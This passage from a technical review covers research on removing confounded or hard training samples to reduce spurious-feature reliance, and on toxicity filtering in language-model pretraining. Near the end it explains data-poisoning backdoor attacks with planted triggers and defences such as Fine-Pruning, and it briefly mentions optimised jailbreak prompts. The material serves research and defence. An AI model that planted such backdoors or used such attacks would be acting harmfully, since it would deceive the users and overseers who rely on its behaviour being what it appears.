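When this condition holds, the outliers of the majority group are closer to the boundary than any minority sample, so the minority samples don't affect the margin. The classifier converges to the same solution as it would without them, which uses the spurious feature. Discarding majority samples until $p = m$ restores the symmetry and provably lowers worst-group error with high probability.

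The proof requires several conditions:

- The classifier is linear, has the largest possible margin, and separates the training data perfectly.
- All groups have the same distribution, symmetric around different centres.
- The tails of that distribution spread out as the sample grows, as those of a normal distribution do.

If the data are bounded, as in a uniform distribution, $X(p)$ and $X(m)$ approach the same limit. The classifier trained on all the data then already converges to the one that uses only the core feature, and discarding samples brings no benefit. (The abstract attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but the proofs cover normal and similar distributions, whose tails the paper itself classes as light.)

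The condition also limits how strong the spurious feature can be. In the paper's example with normal distributions, if the minority groups have 100 samples and the majority groups 10,000, the condition holds only when the classifier gives the spurious feature less than about 12% of the weight of the core feature. The theorem therefore proves only a mild reliance for such groups, much weaker than networks show on Waterbirds.

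The researchers also looked for the effect in real networks by reducing the last layer of a ResNet-50 to its four main directions of variation and training a linear classifier on those. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups had tails, unlike uniform data. The researchers conclude only that the mechanism might contribute to the success of discarding samples.

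### D3M: deleting the samples that hurt the worst group

Balancing deletes majority samples at random, although some do more harm than others. D3M (Jain et al.) estimates how each training sample affects each group and deletes the harmful samples. It needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data.

The method assumes that a network's confidence on a validation example $z$ is approximately the sum of separate contributions from the training samples. Confidence is defined as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Training sample $i$ contributes $\tau(z)_i$, which is negative if training on that sample makes the network less confident in the correct class of $z$.

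1. Estimate the contributions. An existing technique called TRAK computes how each training and validation example would change the network's weights, compresses these gradients with a random projection, and compares them. The researchers averaged the results over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.
2. Average the contributions over the validation examples in each group $g$, which gives $\tau(g)_i$.
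3. Combine the groups into one score for each training sample, giving more weight to groups with a high loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\beta\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta\ell_g}} .$$

4. Delete every sample with a negative score and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 for old men and 1.2 for old women. With $\beta = 1$, the value the researchers used, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. A picture that raises confidence by 0.02 on old men and lowers it by 0.01 on old women scores 0.27 × 0.02 − 0.73 × 0.01 ≈ −0.002, so D3M deletes it. With $\beta = 0$, both groups would count equally and the picture would stay. A very large $\beta$ would put almost all the weight on the worst group, which is a poor choice if several groups do badly.

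The main test used a version of CelebA in which the network has to tell young people from old ones. Young women and old men make up 40,000 of the 50,000 training images, so gender is a spurious feature.

| Method | Group labels | Images removed | Worst group | Average across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | None | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| Balancing by discarding | Training and validation | 30,000 | 68.5% | 77.6% |
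| Balancing by resampling | Training and validation | None | 75.6% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | None | 74.8% | 80.9% |
| D3M | Validation | About 10,000 | 75.6% | 81.1% |

D3M scored seven points higher than balancing the groups by discarding images, and it removed far fewer images. The introduction says 2.4 times fewer, while the figures in the results section imply three times fewer. D3M only matched resampling, which draws the groups equally often during training and deletes nothing, but unlike resampling, it doesn't need group labels for the training set.

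Some of the deleted pictures may not have been confounded samples. The lowest-scoring groups included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these pictures had labelling errors. The paper's example is a confusion between platinum blond and grey hair, but the network was not learning to predict hair colour, so it is unclear how many of the age labels were wrong. Deleting the five lowest-scoring groups of this kind entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%.

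A second version, Auto-D3M, also does without group labels for the validation set. It assumes that a neglected group depends on different training samples from the rest of its class. It finds the direction in which the contributions vary most between validation examples and splits each class in two along it. Worst-group accuracy reached 76.0% on the age task, as good as with labels. On Waterbirds it was 81.0%, compared with 87.2% for D3M. For MultiNLI, the researchers had to inspect the directions and pick the one that corresponded to negation.

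On ImageNet, Auto-D3M found that the network did badly on red wolves whose coat colour differed from the rest of their class. Accuracy on this group rose from 22.6% to 39.3%, and to 52.4% when people grouped the validation images by hand. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes changed by less than 0.3 points. But the test set has only 50 red wolves, so a few images account for much of the gain.

### A few hard samples account for most of the reliance

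D3M identifies harmful samples but does not show what makes them harmful. Mulchandani and Kim found that whether a sample is harmful depends largely on how hard the core feature is to learn.

They first trained a small ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10 and measured the difficulty of each training image after ten passes through the data. Difficulty was the length of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the predicted probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An image to which the network gives 0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for one other class has a difficulty of 0.14. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the difficulty is 1.13. CIFAR-10 contains no significant spurious cues, so they took difficulty to reflect the core feature.

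They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. To measure reliance, they drew the same line on all the test images of another class. The network assigned almost all of these test images to the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest in that class, but almost none when they were the easiest, even with the widest line. Between these extremes, reliance grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

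The course of training suggests why. When the line was in easy images, the network used it for roughly the first half of training and then stopped. Once a network recognises the object, the error on the image is close to zero, so the line can hardly reduce it. An image whose core feature is hard to learn keeps a large error until the network either uses the line or memorises the image. Training on hard images therefore continues to strengthen the response to the line, and the errors stayed level or rose in the second half of training.

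The result for text is similar but less clear-cut. The researchers removed every sentence pair with a negation word from MultiNLI and then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictory pairs. They measured accuracy on pairs containing "never" from the other classes.

| Pairs with "never" in the training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.2% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.0% |

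The hardest pairs again caused nearly all of the loss. But the easiest ones also lowered the score by 12 points, which does not fit the paper's statement that such samples do not contribute to spurious correlations.

In the CelebA experiment with eyeglasses, removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% did not help, so the few remaining hard samples were enough to maintain the network's reliance on glasses. No significant drop in overall test accuracy was reported.

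### Weak and strong spurious signals

A developer who does not know which men wear glasses can still remove the hardest pictures of them if the spurious signal is weak. When it is weak, glasses have little effect on how quickly the network fits a picture, so men with glasses are spread evenly from the easiest pictures to the hardest. If half of 5,000 men wear glasses, deleting the hardest 10% of all the men removes about 250 with glasses, roughly the ones that do the harm, along with about 250 without.

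Mulchandani and Kim used this rule on CelebA and Hard ImageNet, deleting the same share of the hardest samples from each class. It improved accuracy on women with glasses and reduced the number of dog sleds that the network classified as skis. They did not tune any settings, which would normally require a validation set with examples of the failure. The dog-sled test was small, with 59 training images of dog sleds and 100 of skis.

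If the signal is strong, the same rule is harmful. The network quickly fits any waterbird on water, even one whose shape is hard to recognise, so the confounded samples fall in the easier half of the data. The hardest samples are mostly exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Deleting the hardest 5% of waterbirds could remove every one on land and make land a perfect cue for landbirds. Confident learning can fail in the same way.

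When the signal is strong, developers therefore need group labels to delete the hardest samples from the majority groups only. The birds in each of these groups have the same kind of background, so differences in difficulty mostly come from the bird itself.

Weak signals can also cause errors. In two versions of the CIFAR-10 experiment with the line in randomly chosen images, the strong signal caused 58.0% of the test images with the line to be misclassified, and the weak signal caused 13.8% to be misclassified. It is hard for a developer to tell which case applies. The researchers classified their datasets by checking where the samples with the spurious feature fell in the order of difficulty, which requires knowing which samples have it. Some datasets also fall between the two cases. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data holds almost half of the samples with negation words, and the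 hardest quarter holds 15%.

### What removal cost on Waterbirds

Mulchandani and Kim used group labels for the two datasets with strong signals. The mean in the table weights each group by its share of the original training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.81% | 98.10% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
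| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Deleting the hardest majority samples | 90.93% | 92.48% | 75.88% | 81.07% |

Mulchandani and Kim criticise earlier methods that infer the spurious feature from a network's behaviour for typically lowering overall accuracy. They report no significant drop with their own method on CelebA, but it lowered mean accuracy by 5.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected on Waterbirds when a network stops using the background. However, most of this loss was not necessary for robustness, since deep feature reweighting came within a point of the same worst-group accuracy and kept the mean at 97.0%.

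One likely reason for the loss is the amount of data removed. On Waterbirds, the researchers tested removal rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, then deleted more samples to make the two classes equal in size, even though landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. They removed far more samples than the handful that mattered in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Balancing the classes also makes the gain harder to interpret, since it may have helped by itself. The paper does not compare the Waterbirds result with the result of randomly deleting the same number of samples from the same groups. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, random deletion until all groups were equal in size reached 85.5% with a smaller network, so choosing the hardest samples may have added only a few points.

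### Scoring the core and spurious features separately

A single difficulty score cannot distinguish images that are easy because of the bird from images that are easy because of the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, published in June 2026, proposes a method that uses two scores, each from a different network, and needs no group labels.

The first network learns the spurious feature by concentrating on easy samples, like the separate network in DCWP. After each pass through the data, the researchers give sample $i$ the weight

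$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}_j \ell_j}\right) ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss. A sample with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05.

The researchers then freeze this network, $f_s$, and train a second one, $f_c$, with the loss

$$\ell\bigl(y_i,\; f_c(x_i) + \log f_s(x_i)\bigr) .$$

Suppose an image has a water background, and $f_s$ gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 and "landbird" 0.01, so their logarithms differ by 4.6. If the bird is a waterbird, the sum already favours the right class and $f_c$ has little left to learn. If it is a landbird, $f_c$ has to give "landbird" a score at least 4.6 higher than "waterbird", and it cannot use the background to do so.

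Each sample's spurious score is its average loss over the training of $f_s$, and its core score is its average loss over the training of $f_c$. To check the core score, the researchers trained another network on Waterbirds pictures with the backgrounds removed. For the 100 samples with the highest core scores, its losses agreed closely with those scores (cosine similarity 0.918).

To select a subset, the method divides the samples into two clusters by their losses under $f_s$. It keeps the high-loss samples, which probably lack the shortcut, choosing among them at random if there are too many. It fills any remaining places from the other cluster. For a large subset, it takes the samples with the lowest core scores, which have easy birds, because hard birds on easy backgrounds do the most harm. For a small subset, it samples evenly across the range of core scores, because a subset of only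 easy birds would lack variety.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for standard training on different subsets, with average accuracy in brackets. In the coloured digits, colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training examples. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image datasets with spurious correlations.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
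| All samples | 81.2% (98.0%) | 56.6% (76.0%) | 73.2% (87.3%) | 66.0% (83.3%) |
| Random 10% | 62.2% (96.7%) | 1.8% (24.8%) | 66.0% (81.8%) | 51.1% (76.1%) |
| Random 10% with balanced groups | 92.7% (93.7%) | 71.7% (87.6%) | 70.1% (81.1%) | 84.0% (86.6%) |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% (92.8%) | 83.4% (91.8%) | 79.4% (85.0%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

The method raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets by 6 to 27 points with a tenth of the data. For Waterbirds, the text gives the gain as both 11.33 and 10.44 points, while the table implies 10.76. Average accuracy rose on two datasets but fell by 5 points on Waterbirds, about as much as in Mulchandani and Kim's experiment.

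Balanced random selection did as well as the method on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. The method's success there seems to come from finding the minority samples without labels, with the core score adding little. About 240 of the Waterbirds training images have the unusual background, so a subset of 480 can hold all of them and an equal number of others. On the coloured digits and MetaShift, the method beat balanced selection by 12 and 9 points, but the balanced selection result on the digits had a spread of 14 points either way between runs.

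Removing confounded samples also compares favourably with debiasing methods. On the digits, the best alternative reached 81.5%, using group labels and the whole dataset. The best alternatives reached 76.2% on MetaShift and 78.7% on UrbanCars-B. On Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting did slightly better than removing samples, with 92.1%, and kept average accuracy at 96.7%. Most of the other methods' figures for Waterbirds and the digits come from earlier papers, so small differences there may be due to the training set-up.

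The whole procedure still takes substantial compute because selecting the small subset requires training two networks on all the data. Other developers can reuse the subset once it has been selected.

### Deletion without full retraining

All these methods train a new network after deleting samples. This takes a lot of compute for a large network, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular samples from a network already trained on them. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tried two such methods on spurious features that appear in very few training samples.

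Such features are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a network whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. In their own experiments, they added small shapes or patterns of random noise to between one and several thousand training images of one class. They counted the test images for which adding the same pattern raised the probability of that class by more than a threshold (10 percentage points for ten classes). With the strongest noise pattern, changing one to three of at least 50,000 training images was enough to increase this count significantly.

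Rare natural features can have the same effect. The researchers removed all pictures with one context, such as autumn, from a training set of everyday objects, then put back ten of them, all showing the same class. In five of nine trials, the network then assigned significantly more pictures with that context to that class.

These results need not conflict with the finding that 100 easy images cause almost no errors, because Yang and colleagues counted increases in probability, which can occur without changing the predicted class. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further only at about 10 to 100 samples. The team also chose the samples at random, so some will have had difficult core features. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

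The first deletion method was incremental retraining, which continues to train the existing network without the spurious samples. The second used group influence functions, which estimate from gradients how the weights would have differed without a group of samples. Yang and colleagues report that neither was effective. Incremental retraining may have failed because the remaining images do not contain the pattern, which is also why Linhardt and colleagues' retraining on clean skin images failed.

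D3M also relies on estimates of influence, but only to decide which samples to delete. If an estimate is wrong, D3M may delete a harmless sample or keep a harmful one, but the new network cannot have learned anything from the deleted samples because it was never trained on them.

Full retraining still depends on finding the spurious samples, and when a feature is this rare, missing two or three may preserve some reliance on it. Yang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise added to the training images reduced the reliance without much loss of accuracy. Both can be applied without identifying the spurious samples, but neither removed the reliance completely.

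## How cleaning data can discard rare and minority cases

Many cleaning methods delete the examples that a network fits poorly. Some of these examples, such as images of cows on sand, are correctly labeled and are hard to fit only because the training data contain few others like them.

### Four reasons for a high difficulty score

Researchers often measure an example's difficulty by its EL2N score, the length of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$ early in training, as Mulchandani and Kim did. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.2 for each of four pictures with that label. All four have a difficulty of 1.13, but deleting each one would have a very different effect.

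| Picture labelled "waterbird" | Why it is hard | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| A pigeon on land | The label is wrong | Removes false information |
| A blurred duck on water | The bird is hard to recognise | Can reduce reliance on the water |
| A clear picture of a duck on land | The combination is rare | Makes the background a better predictor |
| A duck that looks much like a pigeon | It lies close to the other class | Removes information about how the classes differ |

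No threshold on the score can remove the pigeon and keep the duck on land. (The blurred duck would score this high only if water were a weak cue.)

When the spurious feature is strong, the score mostly reflects that feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves this for a simplified two-class model. Early in training, the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss from giving both classes equal probability) for every example with the usual background and above log 2 for every exception, however easy or hard the bird is to recognize. Any score that rises with the loss will therefore rank the exceptions as hardest. In Waterbirds pictures, removing the background changed the EL2N scores considerably.

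Training separate networks for the background and the bird, as that paper does, helps distinguish a blurred duck on water from a duck on land, but it does not show whether a picture unlike any other in the dataset is a rare case or a mistake.

### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a single example often cannot settle this question, and that a network therefore has to memorise rare cases and some mistakes alike. He defines the memorisation of example $i$ as

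$$M_i = P_i(S) - P_i(S^{-i}) .$$

Here $S$ is the dataset, $S^{-i}$ is the dataset without example $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that a network trained on the dataset in brackets gives example $i$ its recorded label. If networks trained with a picture of a pelican label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 5% of the time, the picture's memorisation score is 0.90. A typical picture scores close to zero, because the rest of the data is enough to predict its label.

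Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as pelicans seen from behind. A few subpopulations are common, while the many rare ones, called the "long tail", together make up a substantial share of the data. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Feldman assumes that an algorithm often cannot predict the label of a subpopulation that is absent from its training data. If a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorising its one example therefore lowers the error by about $1/n$. If it is far rarer, memorising the example brings almost no benefit. Both kinds of subpopulation appear once in the dataset, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the examples worth memorising from the rest.

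Feldman turns this into a bound. The expected error of any algorithm is at least

$$\text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of single examples it does not fit} ,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each single example that the algorithm fails to fit then adds about $0.47/n$ to the error. About 17% of the examples are single, so an algorithm that fits them poorly has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum, which is about 15% with ten classes.

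Memorising a wrong label can be worthwhile if the example is the only one of its kind and the given label is the most probable. If the dataset has many similar examples with the correct label, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. A developer can therefore delete suspicious labels more safely among common landbirds than among rarer pelicans. This argument assumes that few labels are wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorisation may lower accuracy when many are.

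In this model, a memorised example helps only with its own subpopulation. This may be why Sagawa and colleagues' network memorised every exception in Waterbirds but still did badly on new ones.

### Testing the argument by removing examples

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated memorisation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided retraining many times without each example, which measuring memorisation directly would require.

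On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random examples. The high-scoring examples included mislabelled pictures and outliers as well as unusual but correct ones. Removing them still did more harm, probably because most random examples are easy and contribute little to the network's accuracy.

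Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They found 1,015 pairs in which the network had memorised the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs contained 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training image. Removing all the training images in the pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%.

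The researchers chose those 888 images for their dependence on the removed examples, so a large drop on them is expected. But these images also account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, which means that most of the benefit of the removed examples was confined to a few similar test images, as Feldman's argument predicts. Some pairs are less relevant to rare cases because they are near duplicates or come from the same series of photographs. This was true of nearly all the pairs with an influence above 40 points, but more than 80% of the pairs were below that level.

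A developer who deletes samples and retrains only the last layer of a network may see almost none of the accuracy loss that full retraining would cause, because the earlier layers have already learned from the deleted samples. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets containing 70% of the data. Accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as with all the data, whereas networks trained from scratch on such subsets reached 72.3%.

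### Lost classes and DRoP's quotas

Developers also delete samples to save computing time, and usually judge the result by average accuracy. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) examined in *DROP* how this affects individual classes. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the samples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. With VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, it arguably had the best average accuracy but did very badly on the worst class. It tended to remove the most samples from the classes that were already hardest to classify, and when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely. Other scoring methods, including EL2N, did less damage, and several did slightly better than training on the full dataset.

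The researchers use a model with two classes to explain why balanced data can still be unfair to one class. A single number describes each sample. The easy class is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are the same size, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If a developer randomly discards half of the easy class, the best boundary for the remaining data moves towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%.

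How far the decision boundary moves depends on whether samples are deleted at random. A method that deletes the most typical samples also removes more from the easy class, because that class's samples lie closer together. But it keeps the samples near the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves.

DRoP, short for distributionally robust pruning, applies this idea to deep networks. It trains a network on all the data and measures its recall $r_k$ on held-out examples of each class $k$. To keep a share $d$ of the dataset, it keeps the following share of class $k$, chosen at random:

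$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k) ,$$

where $N_k$ of the $N$ samples belong to class $k$. Take two classes of 500 pictures with recalls of 0.9 and 0.6, and suppose the developer wants to keep half the data. Then $Z$ is 0.25, and DRoP keeps 100 pictures of the easy class and 400 of the hard one. If the formula gives a share above 1, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the surplus among the others.

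A VGG-19 trained on the half of CIFAR-100 that DRoP kept reached 45.4% accuracy on its worst class, compared with 35.8% for one trained on all the data. Average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. Keeping all the data and giving the hard classes more weight raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. On Waterbirds, DRoP considerably improved worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy dropped sharply when DRoP kept less than about 40% of the data.

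Class quotas do not protect a group that nobody has identified within a class. If DRoP keeps a fifth of the waterbirds at random, it keeps about 11 of the 56 on land. DRoP also gives classes with low recall larger quotas, whatever the cause, so a class that is hard because many of its training labels are wrong would get a large quota, and its wrong labels would stay in the data.

### The best samples to keep depend on the dataset

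Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested the effect on groups directly. A coreset is a small part of a dataset selected for training in place of the whole. They compared five scores and several ways of using them on ten datasets with known spurious features, keeping the classes balanced where possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy after selecting 40% of each dataset by EL2N, except in the column for balanced groups, where examples were selected by group label without regard to difficulty.

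| Dataset | Random | Balanced groups | Hardest | Medium difficulty | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 50.5% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 63.9% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 61.8% | 46.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 68.9% | 79.0% |

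Keeping the hardest samples works well on Waterbirds and the coloured digits, where most exceptions are hard. On CelebA, by contrast, keeping the easiest samples works best. One possible reason is that hair colour is difficult to judge in many photographs, so the hardest samples may be those with doubtful labels more often than those showing blond men. On the two text datasets, random selection works better than keeping either the hardest or the easiest samples.

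*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* made a similar comparison with only 10% of the data. Its table also includes D2, a method that combines difficulty with the similarity of images, measured here by CLIP. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Easiest | Random | Hardest | D2 with EL2N and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.88% | 62.15% | 88.13% | 90.39% |
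| Coloured digits | 0.00% | 1.82% | 52.67% | 28.18% |
| MetaShift | 53.47% | 65.97% | 35.19% | 78.01% |
| UrbanCars-B | 35.60% | 51.07% | 28.53% | 58.40% |

On Waterbirds, keeping the hardest samples beat random selection by 26 points, although it lowered average accuracy from 96.7% to 89.5%. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, keeping the hardest samples was the worst choice. The MetaShift result varied by about 20 points either way between three runs, but average accuracy was also far below random selection's. D2 did better than selecting by difficulty alone on three datasets and much worse on the coloured digits.

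The ranking also depends on how much data is kept. On MetaShift, keeping the hardest samples worked better than keeping random ones at 40% of the data, but far worse at 10%. Dharmasiri and colleagues saw the same decline as they kept less data, even though the hardest samples had the weakest spurious correlation. They measured this correlation by dividing the share of a class that has a feature by the share of the whole dataset that has it, and taking the highest value. A value of 1 means no correlation. With 10% of UrbanCars-C kept, the value was 1.54 for the hardest samples, 1.92 for random ones and 2.0 for the easiest.

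Balanced groups are not enough if the samples within them are poor. In one test, each group contributed the same number of samples, but their difficulty varied. Choosing the hardest samples gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and often lower. Mislabelled pictures and pictures too unusual to help also get high difficulty scores, and they make up a larger share of a small subset when the hardest samples are chosen. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved results with the smallest subsets of Waterbirds and MetaShift.

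Some scores measure how far an image lies from the centre of its class or cluster, using a pretrained network's features. In the more realistic datasets, these scores carried little information about the groups. A developer who uses them is therefore less likely to delete a minority group by accident, but also less likely to find one.

Dharmasiri and colleagues advise developers without group labels to favour hard samples and keep enough of them to match the performance of a random subset of the same size. This would probably have helped on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the hardest samples were not a good choice even when 40% of the data was kept. High average accuracy also does not ensure high accuracy on the worst group. Models trained on very small subsets of easy samples often had higher average accuracy than those trained on equally small subsets of hard samples, but lower worst-group accuracy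 than those trained on random subsets.

### Filtering the text that trains language models

Developers of language models usually filter web text for quality and toxicity before training. A toxicity filter that relies on mentions of minority groups will also discard harmless text about them, and even an accurate filter removes examples that could teach a model to recognize abuse.

For *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected text. They found a trade-off between performance on standard benchmarks and the risk of generating toxic text, and concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that toxicity filtering in these experiments also made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions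 in most subject areas.

Li and colleagues asked whether including some toxic text in the training data could make toxicity easier to suppress after training. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with the directions of other features, so suppressing toxicity disrupts those features more. In a small artificial model with 12 features and only four dimensions, they measured the largest overlap between each feature and any other. A rare feature overlapped more than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of it.

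They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The training text for every version contained the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of 5%. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and they trained each version twice. Linear classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the attention heads of the model with 25% 4chan than from those of the model without it. The model with 25% 4chan also had more heads from which classifiers could detect toxicity with high accuracy, which matters more for suppression.

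The researchers suppressed toxicity by steering, which here meant shifting the activations of 30 attention heads while the model was writing. They used 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. Perspective API, an automatic service, rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the model has lost general ability.

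| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

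Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on Toxigen than the clean model was with strong steering, and its prediction loss was much lower. Its advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts was smaller. The clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering had nearly the same toxicity and nearly the same loss.

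The benefit extended beyond steering to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the clean model had a toxicity of 38.9 on Toxigen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 and 13.0, with almost the same loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the two models differed by only about two points on each test.

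The researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers with 200 automatically optimised prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other model. With so few prompts, this difference could be due to chance, and strong steering had also removed much of the other model's general ability.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose beyond that share but stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues warn that the best share has to be found by experiment, and their models were very small by current standards. Adding 4chan also gave the models more text and more informal writing. A comparison with the same amount of harmless forum posts would help to show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity itself. Anyone who can run the model without steering gets the more toxic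 version, so the approach suits a developer who controls how people use the model better than one who publishes its weights.

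## Pruning and filtering against deliberately planted triggers

Attackers can also plant an unwanted feature. They choose a trigger, such as a small coloured square, add it to some of the training pictures, and make sure that these pictures all carry the label of one target class. A network trained on these poisoned samples learns to predict the target class whenever the square appears, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels, so a picture of a plane with the square may be mislabelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the square only to real pictures of birds, so the poisoned samples are correctly labelled but confounded.

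The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. Researchers often leave out inputs that belong to that class, since assigning them to it is correct.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 poisoned pictures to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures per class. The attack succeeded between 74% and almost 100% of the time in their main tests, yet accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed at 92–93%, the same as after training on clean data. Ordinary test data don't reveal a trigger because it appears only when the attacker adds it, whereas an accidental cue such as the carton watermark also occurs in ordinary test pictures, sometimes with the wrong class, so a developer may notice the errors it causes. A trigger also contributes nothing to the task, so any accuracy lost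 on ordinary pictures in removing it is an unintended side effect. Making a network ignore the background, by contrast, may lower its accuracy by design.

### Fine-Pruning

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg consider a user who gets a trained network from an untrusted company and has only clean data to check it with. Their defence relies on an earlier observation that triggers activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

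1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

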